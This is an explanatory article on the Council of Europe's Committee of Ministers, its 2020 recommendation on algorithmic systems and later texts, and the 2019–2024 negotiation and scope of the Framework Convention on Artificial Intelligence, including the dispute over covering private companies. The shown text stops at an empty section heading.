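# The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

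## The Committee of Ministers and its 2020 recommendation on algorithmic systems

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, based in Strasbourg. Ten states founded it in 1949. All 27 members of the European Union belong to it, but it is not an EU body and is distinct from the European Council and the Council of the European Union, which are both EU institutions. Its best-known achievement is the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds every member state and that individuals can invoke before the European Court of Human Rights.

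The Committee of Ministers makes the Council of Europe's decisions. It has adopted non-binding texts on algorithms and AI since 2018, and on 17 May 2024 it adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention"), which is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Committee's main text on the subject before the treaty was Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 on algorithmic systems, from April 2020.

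### How the Committee makes standards

Every member state has one representative on the Committee and one vote. The representatives are the foreign ministers, each of whom appoints a Deputy to act between sessions, according to CVCE's *The Committee of Ministers* (2012). The ministers meet once a year and the Deputies, who are the states' permanent representatives in Strasbourg, meet weekly, according to the Council of Europe. The Deputies therefore do most of the work. They adopted the 2020 recommendation, while the Convention went to the ministers' annual session. Meetings are private unless the Committee decides otherwise, under *Chapter IV* of the Council of Europe's founding Statute.

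A recommendation formally requires every vote cast to be in favour, and those voting must make up a majority of the whole Committee. The Deputies stopped applying that rule in November 1994. The organisation's Legal Adviser, Jörg Polakiewicz, explained the "gentleman's agreement" they follow instead in *Roundtable on Regulation in the 21st Century* in February 2021. No delegation insists on unanimity if two-thirds of the votes cast are in favour and those votes come from a majority of all representatives. With 46 states, a recommendation can pass by 24 votes to 12 if the other ten abstain.

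The Committee seldom drafts anything itself. Instead, it sets up expert committees. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021) contains their current rules. Steering committees plan the work in a whole field, such as education or the media, and ad hoc committees have a narrower task. Both answer directly to the Committee of Ministers, and every government names a representative to them. Smaller subordinate bodies work under them and may consist of independent experts or of officials from only some states. Each committee's terms of reference fix its tasks, completion date and membership. The Secretary General presents the terms, and the Committee of Ministers approves them for at most one budget cycle. A steering committee decides by two-thirds of the votes cast. Other committees vote only on procedure. On substance, they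 must agree unanimously or report the majority view and note any dissents.

The Secretary General (the Swiss politician Alain Berset since 2024) directs the organisation's staff, the Secretariat. Neither has a vote, but the Secretary General convenes the expert committees, draws up their agendas with the chair and prepares their papers, and the Secretariat is responsible for the explanatory memoranda that accompany recommendations and treaties. The Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of delegations from national parliaments, has no decision-making power here. It gives opinions on draft treaties, sends non-voting representatives to the expert committees, and addresses proposals to the Committee of Ministers, which should reply within six months "whenever possible", according to the Council of Europe's *Information on Committee of Ministers' adopted texts*.

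### Declarations, recommendations and conventions

A convention is a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it, whereas a recommendation is not binding. Article 15.b of the Statute of the Council of Europe (1949) allows the Committee to make recommendations to governments and ask what they have done in response. Declarations are weaker than recommendations. The Statute does not provide for them, and Polakiewicz describes them as political statements that take stock of a problem, whereas recommendations advise governments to put particular principles into practice.

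Recommendations have practical advantages over treaties. They are easier to draft, they apply to all member states from the day of adoption, and the Committee can replace them when circumstances change. Governments also take them seriously. A state that cannot or will not follow a passage may record a "reservation", although this makes no strict legal sense for a text that is not binding. Ireland withdrew some of its reservations to a recommendation on police data in 1998. By then the recommendation had become binding on some states, because the parties to the Schengen border agreement had undertaken by treaty to meet its standard.

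This is the assessment of the organisation's own lawyer, and he cites only one such case, Schengen, out of nearly a thousand recommendations. His other argument, that recommendations can prepare governments for a treaty, is better supported. The 2001 Convention on Cybercrime followed recommendations of 1989 and 1995, and Polakiewicz said in 2021 that the same thing was happening with AI.

### The first texts on algorithms

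The Committee's work on algorithmic systems began with internet policy. In March 2018 it adopted CM/Rec(2018)2 on internet intermediaries, meaning search engines, social networks and other companies through which users reach content. Its guidelines were divided into obligations of states and responsibilities of companies, and the 2020 recommendation used the same division. *Algorithms and Human Rights*, a study by MSI-NET, the expert committee on internet intermediaries, was published the same month and covered not only privacy but also issues such as fair trial, free expression and elections.

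In its *Declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* of 13 February 2019, the Committee warned of a growing threat to people's right to form opinions and take decisions independently of automated systems. It was concerned that machine learning could infer intimate facts from ordinary data, find individual weaknesses and exploit them, at times without the person noticing. The Committee encouraged states to hold public debates on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. It did not define unlawful manipulation, but suggested that influence might cross the line if it is subliminal, exploits a vulnerability or cognitive bias, or encroaches on independent decision-making. It also raised the possibility of protection beyond data protection law, since companies can target people using data that is not personal.

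Later that month, a conference in Helsinki, "Governing the Game Changer", covered the same issues. In another study, published in 2019, the legal scholar Karen Yeung examined who should be responsible for harm from advanced digital systems. Yeung argued that those who build and use such systems should not be able to gain power through them without bearing responsibility for the consequences.

Two other Council of Europe instruments deal with related subjects. In December 2018 the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, a body of experts from the member states, adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. Convention 108, a 1981 data protection treaty, binds its parties. A 2018 protocol modernised it, and the modernised text is called Convention 108+. The 2020 recommendation acknowledges the convention's importance but describes the effects of algorithmic systems on human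 rights as broader than data protection.

### What CM/Rec(2020)1 contains

The draft came from MSI-AUT, an expert committee on automated data processing and AI to which Yeung also belonged. The experts' final version, the Council of Europe's *Addressing the impacts of Algorithms on Human Rights*, went to the steering committee on media and information society, where governments are represented. Campaigners thought the text could still be weakened at this stage. In *Algorithmic accountability*, Access Now, a digital rights group that had commented on the draft with the Wikimedia Foundation in August 2019, urged the government representatives to adopt the strongest text they could.

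The Deputies adopted the recommendation on 8 April 2020, in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Agence Europe's *Committee of Ministers publishes guidelines to prevent human rights violations* described it as a call for precaution in using algorithms against the virus, while governments were discussing digital tracking of their citizens. The text went to the 47 member states of the time, including Russia, which left the organisation in 2022.

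The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems* (2020) consists of a preamble, nine recommendations to governments and an appendix of guidelines. Part A of the appendix covers scope, part B the obligations of states and part C the responsibilities of companies.

Part A defines algorithmic systems broadly, as applications that, "often using mathematical optimisation techniques", perform tasks such as collecting, sorting and classifying data, making recommendations or taking decisions. The definition covers spam filters and programs that flag welfare claims for investigation, whether or not they learn from data. The term "high risk" applies only to processes or decisions that can have serious consequences for individuals, or in which the lack of any alternative makes an infringement of rights particularly likely. A typical example is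 a public service that nobody can opt out of. Under the recommendation, states should refuse a system if it carries a high risk of irreversible damage, or if it is so opaque that human control becomes impractical.

Most of part B concerns what a state should do when it buys, builds or regulates such systems. The main safeguard is the human rights impact assessment, a study of how a system could affect people's rights. States and their contractors should carry one out before procurement, during development and at regular intervals in use, and trade secrets should not prevent this. For high-risk systems, the assessment should be mandatory and independent experts should review it. If it reveals a significant risk that nobody can mitigate, public authorities should not use the system, and any already using it should stop, at least until they find a remedy. The Committee also wanted the public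 to debate which public services should never be left to algorithms.

People should be told from the first contact when an algorithm is making or assisting a decision that may significantly affect their rights. They should then be able to contest the decision, and no form or contract can waive that right. Someone who loses a benefit through such a decision, for example, should receive a plain explanation, a hearing, a thorough review and the possibility of a decision made without automation. If the complaint fails, they should still be able to go to court. Independent institutions should track these challenges and use the results to correct the systems, so that the same errors do not recur. The recommendation also protects people who try to make themselves unreadable to machines, for instance by obfuscation, as a valid exercise of control over their own data, subject to limits in law.

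Most of the guidelines use "should". The statement that states "shall refrain" from violating human rights through algorithmic systems restates a duty under the European Convention on Human Rights rather than creating a new one. The provisions on impact assessments and the route to a non-automated decision are mostly worded as advice. ECNL, a centre for non-profit law that had contributed suggestions, welcomed parts of the text but wanted an explicit duty to consult civil society when states draft laws and assess systems. The guidelines on those two steps refer only to stakeholders and affected parties in general. The recommendations to governments do name civil society, but as part of a long list of groups to consult.

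### What the text can ask of companies

Part C is based on the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which hold that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights whether or not the state meets its own obligations. The Council of Europe says companies of every size "must exercise due diligence", but neither the recommendation nor the Guiding Principles are binding, so neither imposes sanctions on companies that fail to do so. Under Part C, companies should make human reviewers accessible to customers, publish the number and type of complaints they receive, submit high-risk systems to independent review and give researchers access to relevant data.

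In paragraph C.1.3, which goes furthest, the Committee said that companies should uphold six of the standards for states "irrespective of whether corresponding regulatory action has been taken by States". One of the six is that people should know when an algorithm has a part in a decision. An employer that uses software to sort job applications, for example, should tell applicants so at the outset, even in a country with no law on the subject.

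However, an applicant who finds out afterwards has no claim under the recommendation. The Committee addressed it to governments, which are free to ignore it, and it can reach companies only through them. C.1.3 provides a published standard that a regulator, a public buyer or a campaigner can use to judge a company's conduct. The six standards also leave out the right to a non-automated decision. They include only a milder provision that companies should keep human reviewers available.

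Research on AI firms gives reason to doubt that published standards change much by themselves. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared 56 guidance documents from public and non-profit bodies with the answers of 130 AI practitioners, ten of whom they also interviewed. The documents recommended involving outsiders to shift power towards affected communities and catch risks early. The practitioners mostly involved them for commercial reasons, such as customer value or legal compliance. The study did not test CM/Rec(2020)1, and most of its participants came from an online survey platform, but the Committee's request that companies consult consumer groups and human rights advocates is the same kind of guidance. Since compliance was one of the practitioners' motives, the findings suggest that a legal duty would have more effect.

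### Whether governments acted on it

By 8 May 2020, a month after the Committee adopted the recommendation, experts at Ukraine's broadcasting regulator had translated it into Ukrainian, according to a message on the Internet Rights and Principles mailing list. Translation is one of the nine things the Committee asked of governments, but it does not show that any authority changed how it bought, tested or abandoned algorithmic systems.

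Such evidence is hard to find, partly because of the recommendation's wording. Under paragraph 9, governments should regularly review their measures and report on them at home and within the Committee of Ministers, but the paragraph sets no date or format. The Committee also decides what to publish from its private meetings. Even a change in national law would not be conclusive, because more than half of the member states are also in the European Union, whose binding AI Act of 2024 covers some of the same ground.

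The recommendation more clearly influenced the Council of Europe's own treaty. The Explanatory Report, the official commentary on the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024), lists both the 2019 declaration and CM/Rec(2020)1 among the texts that the negotiators took into account, along with work by the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the EU. The negotiators drew on the OECD's work to define an AI system, and they distinguished AI from simpler software that follows rules written entirely by people. The 2020 definition had no such limit, so a benefits calculator that follows a fixed formula can fall under the recommendation but outside the treaty.

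### Later texts

The Committee kept issuing non-binding texts while the ad hoc committee CAHAI and its successor worked towards the treaty. In March 2021 the Committee of Ministers adopted a declaration on automated decisions about social benefits and services. Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s Committee of Ministers adopts declaration on AI-enabled social services* highlights the declaration's call for human oversight to catch errors when authorities grant or withdraw support. In November 2021, CM/Rec(2021)8 updated a 2010 recommendation on profiling, the use of personal data to sort people into categories and predict their behaviour. CM/Rec(2022)13, adopted in April 2022, addressed the effects of digital technologies on freedom of expression.

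The pace of recommendations increased in 2026. *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence*, adopted on 4 March, returned to impact assessments, this time with discrimination as the main concern, and advised states to consider giving equality bodies the right to test AI systems themselves. The Committee adopted a recommendation on technology-facilitated violence against women and girls the same day, and one on online safety in April.

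On 4 September 2026 the Council of Europe announced a recommendation on AI literacy, which the Committee had adopted that week in Monaco. Its 22 principles cover how AI systems work and how they affect rights, democracy and human relationships. The Committee recommended that governments teach these principles in schools and to the wider public, and that they train teachers and officials. It linked the recommendation to Article 20 of the Convention, on digital literacy and skills. According to the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Democratic Societies* (2026), governments should review within five years how they have carried out the recommendation, a deadline that CM/Rec(2020)1 did not have.

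## How the treaty was negotiated, 2019 to 2024

Two expert committees worked on the Convention over five years. CAHAI, which worked from 2019 to 2021, studied whether a legal framework on AI was feasible and what it might contain. Its successor, the CAI, negotiated the treaty between April 2022 and March 2024. Civil society groups helped write CAHAI's papers, but the CAI left the drafting to a closed group of governments and the EU.

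### CAHAI and the choice of a framework convention

Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the treaty to the Committee of Ministers' session in Helsinki on 16 and 17 May 2019, where the ministers recognised the need to examine a possible legal framework for AI. On 11 September, the Deputies approved the terms of reference for the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). They wanted CAHAI to produce a feasibility study and potential elements of a legal framework, both based on "broad multi-stakeholder consultations" (Council of Europe, 2020).

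Gregor Strojin of Slovenia chaired CAHAI, which divided its work among three groups. The Policy Development Group worked on the feasibility study, the Legal Framework Group was to turn it into legal proposals, and a third group handled consultations and outreach. Non-governmental organisations took part in the writing. Eleftherios Chelioudakis of Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek digital rights organisation, worked on the study for four months as a member of the Policy Development Group.

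CAHAI adopted the feasibility study on 17 December 2020. One option was to update existing treaties, for instance through a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights or changes to the Convention on Cybercrime, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe’s CAHAI adopts feasibility study on AI legal framework*. Another was a new binding treaty, either an ordinary convention or a framework convention. An ordinary convention imposes more concrete obligations and gives rights to people and companies, while a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable discretion in applying them. Stoyanova notes that the Council of Europe has seldom used framework conventions.

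The study gave three reasons for preferring a framework convention: detailed obligations for AI systems might be premature, states would be more willing to bind themselves to general ones, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Homo Digitalis (2020), commenting on a draft that September, thought both forms were serious options but preferred an ordinary convention. Choosing a framework convention did not in itself rule out individual rights. As the Icelandic parliamentarian Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir later pointed out, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities contains some.

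CAHAI's last paper, "Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence", followed on 3 December 2021. It suggested classifying AI systems as low, high or unacceptable risk, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*, and proposed definitions of terms such as "AI provider", "AI user" and "AI subject". It also favoured a mix of individual rights and obligations. The Convention has no such risk categories, and its central provisions impose duties on states. Civil society groups therefore asked the negotiators, in Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), to use the 2021 paper as the baseline for later drafts and strengthen it.

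### Who took part in the CAI

The Committee of Ministers created the CAI in 2021 to negotiate the legal instrument. Its instructions called for a text that was "conducive to innovation" and could include a binding instrument "of a transversal character", meaning one that applied across sectors. It was not certain at first that this would be a framework convention. The CAI's papers of September 2022 and January 2023 still have the word "framework" in square brackets, which negotiators use for wording they have not agreed.

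Ambassador Thomas Schneider of Switzerland chaired the committee, which held ten plenary meetings. Eleven non-member states joined the member states and the EU in the negotiations, according to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report. Seven were the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. According to the Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023), the other four, Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay, received observer status only on 4 October 2023, when the committee was about to begin its second reading.

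Another 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. International organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO were also observers, along with Council of Europe bodies, including the Parliamentary Assembly.

### The European Commission and the AI Act

The EU was working at the same time on its AI Act, which its member states would have to apply. In August 2022, after the CAI had circulated a first "zero draft" of the treaty, the European Commission sent EU governments a letter telling them not to engage further in the negotiations. The news site Euractiv reported the letter, and Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes it.

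The European Commission sought to negotiate for the EU because EU law bars member states from concluding an international agreement on their own if it could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. A treaty on AI could do both. In November 2022 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, authorised the Commission to negotiate for the Union on matters within its exclusive competence. The stated purpose was to protect the integrity of EU law and keep the treaty consistent with it. The Commission's delegation included people from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

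Eight civil society organisations objected to the interruption. Their statement, published by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), accused the EU of effectively suspending its members' participation while it sorted out its own role. They accepted that the treaty and the AI Act overlapped, but argued that the Act was the work of internal market ministries, while the treaty belonged to those responsible for fundamental rights. According to Insight EU Monitoring, the CAI had planned its next plenary for 23 to 25 November. It met in January 2023 instead.

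In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes argued that the Commission wanted to use the treaty to spread the AI Act's approach internationally, and had therefore told its delegates to slow the work until the Act was finished. They also complained that many governments were now sending officials from economic ministries rather than human rights experts. All three were campaigners who opposed the delay, and the Commission's formal request for a mandate could equally have come from a simpler wish to avoid conflicting obligations.

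The timetables for the treaty and the EU's AI Act converged. In January 2023 the Secretariat still expected the treaty negotiations to end that September, but by October it was aiming for March 2024. The European Parliament adopted the AI Act on 13 March 2024, and the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) finished the treaty the next day. The EU could therefore negotiate the last provisions knowing what its own law would contain. When the EU decided in August 2024 to sign the Convention, it specified that it would implement the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law.

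### The closed drafting group

At its second plenary, from 21 to 23 September 2022, the CAI set up a group to draft the treaty. The group would consist of "potential Parties" and report to the plenary (Council of Europe, 2022). This rule admitted governments and the EU but excluded the Parliamentary Assembly and the civil society and industry observers.

Euractiv reported in January 2023 that the United States had requested the closed group to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Its anonymous sources said that the committee had never formally decided on the American proposal, but that the Secretariat had recorded it in the minutes as a decision. They attributed this to pressure from the United States, whose signature the Council of Europe wanted. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* repeated the account.

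The list of decisions is dated 23 September 2022, the last day of the meeting, which makes it less likely that the Secretariat invented the decision months later. However, the list does not record who proposed the group or whether anyone discussed it, and the fuller minutes are dated 13 January 2023. The delegations may have noticed the decision in September and not objected, or some may not have realised they had taken one.

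The third plenary, from 11 to 13 January 2023, was a clear opportunity to reverse the exclusion of civil society organisations from the drafting group. AlgorithmWatch, CAIDP, Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis, the Istanbul Bar Association and CINGO, the conference of international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, had written to Schneider to complain of their exclusion and ask to join the group, or at least to watch its meetings without speaking. CINGO also pointed to its special status with the Council. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) records that four member states, which it does not name, supported closer observation of the drafting.

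The groups argued that the closure broke with the Council of Europe's own standards on civil participation in political decisions. Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes contrasted it with the modernisation of Convention 108, the data protection treaty, in which civil society had taken part. In a later statement, Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023), eleven organisations cited the CAI's terms of reference, which instructed it to strengthen the "meaningful participation of civil society in its work".

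Schneider replied that involving outsiders in treaty negotiations did not mean opening every discussion to them. Civil society, academics and industry had already contributed extensively through CAHAI, he said, and the new procedure would keep them involved. A plenary would come before and after every drafting group meeting. Within a few days of each meeting, all participants would receive the new text with reasons for the changes, and they could propose amendments until the next plenary. He said this was inclusive and respected "long-established practices of intergovernmental cooperation". The committee noted the objections and upheld its decision. At the same meeting it admitted four more organisations as observers, including Digitale Gesellschaft.

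The Secretariat later made some concessions. In October 2023, the Secretariat and the chair met the delegations that had no seat in the drafting group, briefed them on the drafting group's two informal meetings that summer and answered questions. In December, the group would meet for two days before the full committee's plenary so that those delegations could respond to its latest work.

This procedure failed when the negotiators settled the treaty's scope. Ævarsdóttir (2024) wrote in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the drafting group agreed some of the final compromises so late that the plenary had "no time for meaningful analysis and debate". She followed the negotiations for the Parliamentary Assembly and attended several plenaries. Jan Kleijssen, one of the two Council of Europe directors supporting the CAI until he retired in January 2023, also said the process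 had moved away from the open model originally planned.

Secrecy also makes it difficult to establish which governments were responsible for particular changes. Stoyanova found nothing about individual states' positions in the public records of the plenaries. The main exception is a set of comments on the zero draft from September 2022, which Statewatch obtained and published along with the draft. In these comments, Switzerland asked the committee to make the draft public. The United Kingdom, in its "initial official-level views", warned against burdening companies and, unlike several other delegations, did not ask for the treaty to cover the private sector.

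### How the text changed

The CAI published the later drafts itself, starting with the revised zero draft of January 2023. The table gives the main stages.

| Draft | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | Summer 2022 | Applied only to AI systems operated by the public sector; allowed EU states to apply EU law among themselves |
| Revised zero draft | 6 January 2023 | Rearranged the chapters; became the basis for negotiation |
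| Consolidated working draft | 7 July 2023 | Dropped the article on health and the environment; left the scope open |
| Draft framework convention | 18 December 2023 | Restored health and the environment; set out three options for private companies |
| Final draft | March 2024 | Replaced the options with a compromise; dropped health and the environment again, along with human review |

The January 2023 plenary accepted the structure of the revised zero draft but left every delegation free to dispute its substance. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute presented HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks of AI systems, and the plenary separated it from the treaty. The treaty would contain a general duty to assess risks, and a non-binding document would explain how to do so, so governments could finish the treaty without first agreeing on a detailed method.

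Many basic questions were still open when the CAI began its second reading in October 2023. Delegations disagreed about whether the opening article should refer to "rights" as well as principles and obligations, how to define AI, and how far to exempt national security and research. Some proposed protection for whistle-blowers and public registers of high-risk systems, neither of which became an article of the treaty. Others wanted to restore the article on health and the environment. They succeeded in December, but it was removed in the third and final reading.

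The negotiators settled the definition of AI much more easily than the treaty's scope. The OECD revised its definition on 8 November 2023, and the negotiators adopted it almost unchanged, partly so that countries would use the same terms. On scope, the December text still offered three options on private companies, and the version sent out before the last plenary added opt-out clauses. The drafting group then replaced all of these with what is now Article 3, under which each Party declares how it will deal with private companies.

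Stoyanova concludes from the successive texts that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, especially by regulating private actors only indirectly. This is convincing for the provisions they removed, such as the references to human review. On the private sector, however, the treaty goes further than the zero draft, which did not cover it at all, though not as far as CAHAI had proposed. In the last round, the negotiators also added a duty on Parties to report on how they deal with private companies, and a twelve-month deadline for the Conference of the Parties to adopt its rules of procedure.

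### From the Reykjavik Summit to adoption

The member states' heads of state and government met in Reykjavik on 16 and 17 May 2023, for only the fourth summit in the organisation's history. They committed to finishing the Convention "as a priority", according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence*, and called it a framework convention without the brackets. The commitment did not resolve the disputed provisions, but it made failure more embarrassing. In October 2023 the Secretariat described the negotiations as the Council of Europe's top priority and wanted the treaty ready for its 75th anniversary in May 2024.

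The CAI submitted its text on 15 March 2024, and five days later the Committee of Ministers asked the Parliamentary Assembly for an opinion as soon as possible. Ævarsdóttir, who wrote the Assembly's report, thought the haste had harmed the result. She still proposed no amendment on private companies, because she thought it unrealistic to reopen a compromise that had been so hard to reach. The Assembly adopted its opinion on 18 April by 66 votes to none.

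In Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the members welcomed the treaty but proposed eleven amendments. Two would have replaced the exemptions for national security and defence with a power to restrict the treaty's application where necessary. Others would have:

- named free and fair elections among the democratic processes that states must protect
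- restored an article on health and the environment, and included the environment in risk management
- added judicial review and human review to the provisions on remedies and safeguards
- protected whistle-blowers
- given national oversight bodies powers to investigate and act on complaints
- involved national parliaments and the Assembly in following up the treaty

In its remaining amendment, the Assembly wanted states to create mechanisms through which they could impose a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they considered incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The draft only required states to "assess the need" for one.

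The Committee of Ministers accepted none of the Assembly's eleven proposals. The articles concerned are substantially the same in the March text, reproduced in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), and in the version that the Council of Europe (2024) published on adoption. The paragraph on complaints stayed as it was, even though the Assembly would have settled for a mention of judicial review in the Explanatory Report. The Committee did make small drafting changes. In Article 16, for example, the March draft listed what risk management measures "should" do, and the final version removed the word, so the whole list came under the stronger "shall" at the start of the sentence.

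The Assembly's opinion was only advisory, and it came a month before the planned adoption. By then the text was also a compromise with the EU and eleven non-member states, so any substantial change risked reopening the negotiations. These constraints probably explain the result better than the merits of the amendments, several of which resembled wording from the CAI's earlier drafts.

The foreign ministers adopted the Convention in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024, exactly five years after the end of the Helsinki session. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* reports that Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General, presented the Convention as a standard for states on different continents that share the same values. The ministers agreed to open it for signature in Vilnius that September.

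## Whom and what the Convention covers

Article 2 of the Convention defines an AI system, and Article 3 specifies whose activities the Convention covers and which are exempt.

### What counts as an AI system

Article 2 of the Convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs. These can be decisions, recommendations, predictions or content, and they can affect the physical world or a virtual one. Because the system must infer how to generate its outputs, the definition covers software that ranks job applicants using patterns it has found in past hiring decisions, but not a program that applies a human-written rule to reject everyone without a degree.

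The negotiators tried other definitions first. The January 2023 draft referred to functions commonly associated with human intelligence. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from July, had a much broader definition. It covered any algorithmic system that used statistical or other mathematical methods to generate content or to assist or replace human decisions, which could have included a simple credit score. It would also have allowed the Conference of the Parties, the body that will follow up on the treaty, to reinterpret the definition as technology changed.

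By December they had replaced this with the November 2023 definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report cites the quality of the OECD's work and the advantage of common terms. Stoyanova notes that the definition also matches the one in the AI Act. Parties may make the Convention's definition more precise in their own law but may not narrow it.

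A system that meets the definition is covered only if activities in its "lifecycle" could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The lifecycle runs from planning and data collection to retirement. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022), Türkiye asked for the early stages to be included. It gave the example of a system that summarises crime data. If the data came mainly from areas where minorities live, the system would wrongly show that minorities commit the most crime.

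### Public authorities and those acting for them

Article 3(1)(a) requires each Party to apply the whole Convention to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors "acting on their behalf". Public authorities include any body under public law, from a municipality to a supranational organisation, and private persons exercising official powers. The Council of Europe counts companies as acting on an authority's behalf when they work under a contract with it or provide public services for it, so a government cannot avoid the treaty by outsourcing a system.

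Stoyanova compares this with the general international rules on state responsibility, under which a state is responsible for bodies that exercise its powers or act on its instructions. The difficult cases are services that states have only sometimes provided themselves. The treaty does not define "on their behalf", and lawyers have long disagreed about what makes a function public.

### The dispute over private companies

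Article 4 of the first draft of the treaty, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022), applied "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The final treaty is therefore weaker on companies than the first draft. Statewatch mistakenly described the first draft as covering only systems operated by the public sector, perhaps because the draft contained additional requirements for that sector.

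The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) kept the reference to private actors and added an article on essential goods and services, including employment. Under that article, states had to ensure that AI complied with existing laws requiring public and private actors to respect human rights. States also had to ensure that these actors received effective guidance on preventing and reducing harm.

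The July 2023 text omitted the reference and applied to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, without specifying who operated them. Stoyanova interprets this as the end of direct regulation of companies. Ævarsdóttir interpreted the very similar Option A in the December 2023 draft differently, and supported it because it did not exclude companies. Ævarsdóttir's interpretation is closer to the wording, since a rule that covers all systems also covers those operated by companies.

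The December draft had two alternatives to Option A. Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them, while states would take "appropriate steps" regarding other private entities. Option C covered everyone in principle, but states would only have to deal with private-sector risks "progressively".

The United States wanted the treaty to bind public bodies only. In June 2023 it proposed an opt-in, under which the treaty would apply to a country's companies only if its government chose to include them. American technology groups also lobbied against binding duties for companies. SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* describes a letter in which three of them warned Secretary of State Antony Blinken against surrendering regulatory authority to an unelected European body. Their opponents also wrote to Blinken, arguing in a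 letter quoted by Ævarsdóttir that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should seek an exception for itself instead of asking every other country to give up safeguards.

The European Commission wanted the Convention to cover both the public and private sectors by default. It opposed the American plan because it was concerned about human rights in the private sector, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) reports that the Commission was willing to accept a temporary opt-out from certain obligations for companies. In ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024), civil society groups asked the negotiators "to cover equally the public and private sectors".

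The talks stalled at the plenary of 23 to 26 January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. In March, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom still supported the American position, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*.

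European governments also had reasons to compromise. Squire Patton Boggs lists Germany, France, Spain and five other EU states as preferring more signatories over a more ambitious text. According to the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, fewer states tend to ratify human rights treaties when the provisions are more rigid. All five countries that had threatened to stay out later signed the Convention, but none had ratified it by 23 October 2026.

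### The compromise and its critics

Under Article 3(1)(b), every Party must "address risks and impacts" from private actors' AI in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. It can either apply the principles and main obligations in Chapters II to VI to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". Each Party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may amend the declaration at any time. The article does not prevent a Party from moving from the first option to the second.

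This was only a partial victory for the American opt-in, although Squire Patton Boggs considered it a victory. Under the American proposal, a state that took no action would have had no treaty obligations for its companies' AI, whereas the final text still requires it to address the risks.

The extent of this duty is less clear. The Council of Europe explains that the duty is binding and that a state cannot fulfil it merely by acknowledging the risks. However, the state need not pass new legislation and may use "administrative and voluntary measures". A government could therefore try to comply by promoting a voluntary code of conduct for companies, provided this is an appropriate response to the risk.

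The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe called the different treatment of private companies "a significant loophole", since companies develop and operate many AI systems. Its rapporteur, Ævarsdóttir, described the arrangement as "à la carte" and objected that nobody could predict what the treaty would require of companies in a given country. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions similarly objected to non-binding regulation. Critics also pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights already requires states to protect people against abuses by private parties.

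This last point also supports the treaty's defenders. Article 3 forbids a Party from using the second option to reduce its existing human rights obligations, so a member state that relies on a weak voluntary code can still violate the European Convention. The United States, Canada and Japan are not bound by the European Convention, so the loophole is most serious for non-European states, for which the negotiators created it.

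Stoyanova doubts that the two options are clearly distinct. The Explanatory Report supports her, because it allows states to use existing laws, guidance and other non-binding measures to implement Chapters II to VI as well. The main difference is that a state choosing the first option has to deal with each subject in the chapters, including discrimination, oversight and remedies, while the second option sets only the general aim of keeping AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

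The drafters expected states that chose the second option to do more as their regulation of companies developed. Ævarsdóttir hoped that peer pressure and the reports that Parties must make on both halves of Article 3(1) would have a similar effect. These hopes are plausible, but the treaty sets no deadline for states to move to full application.

### One recruitment tool under three declarations

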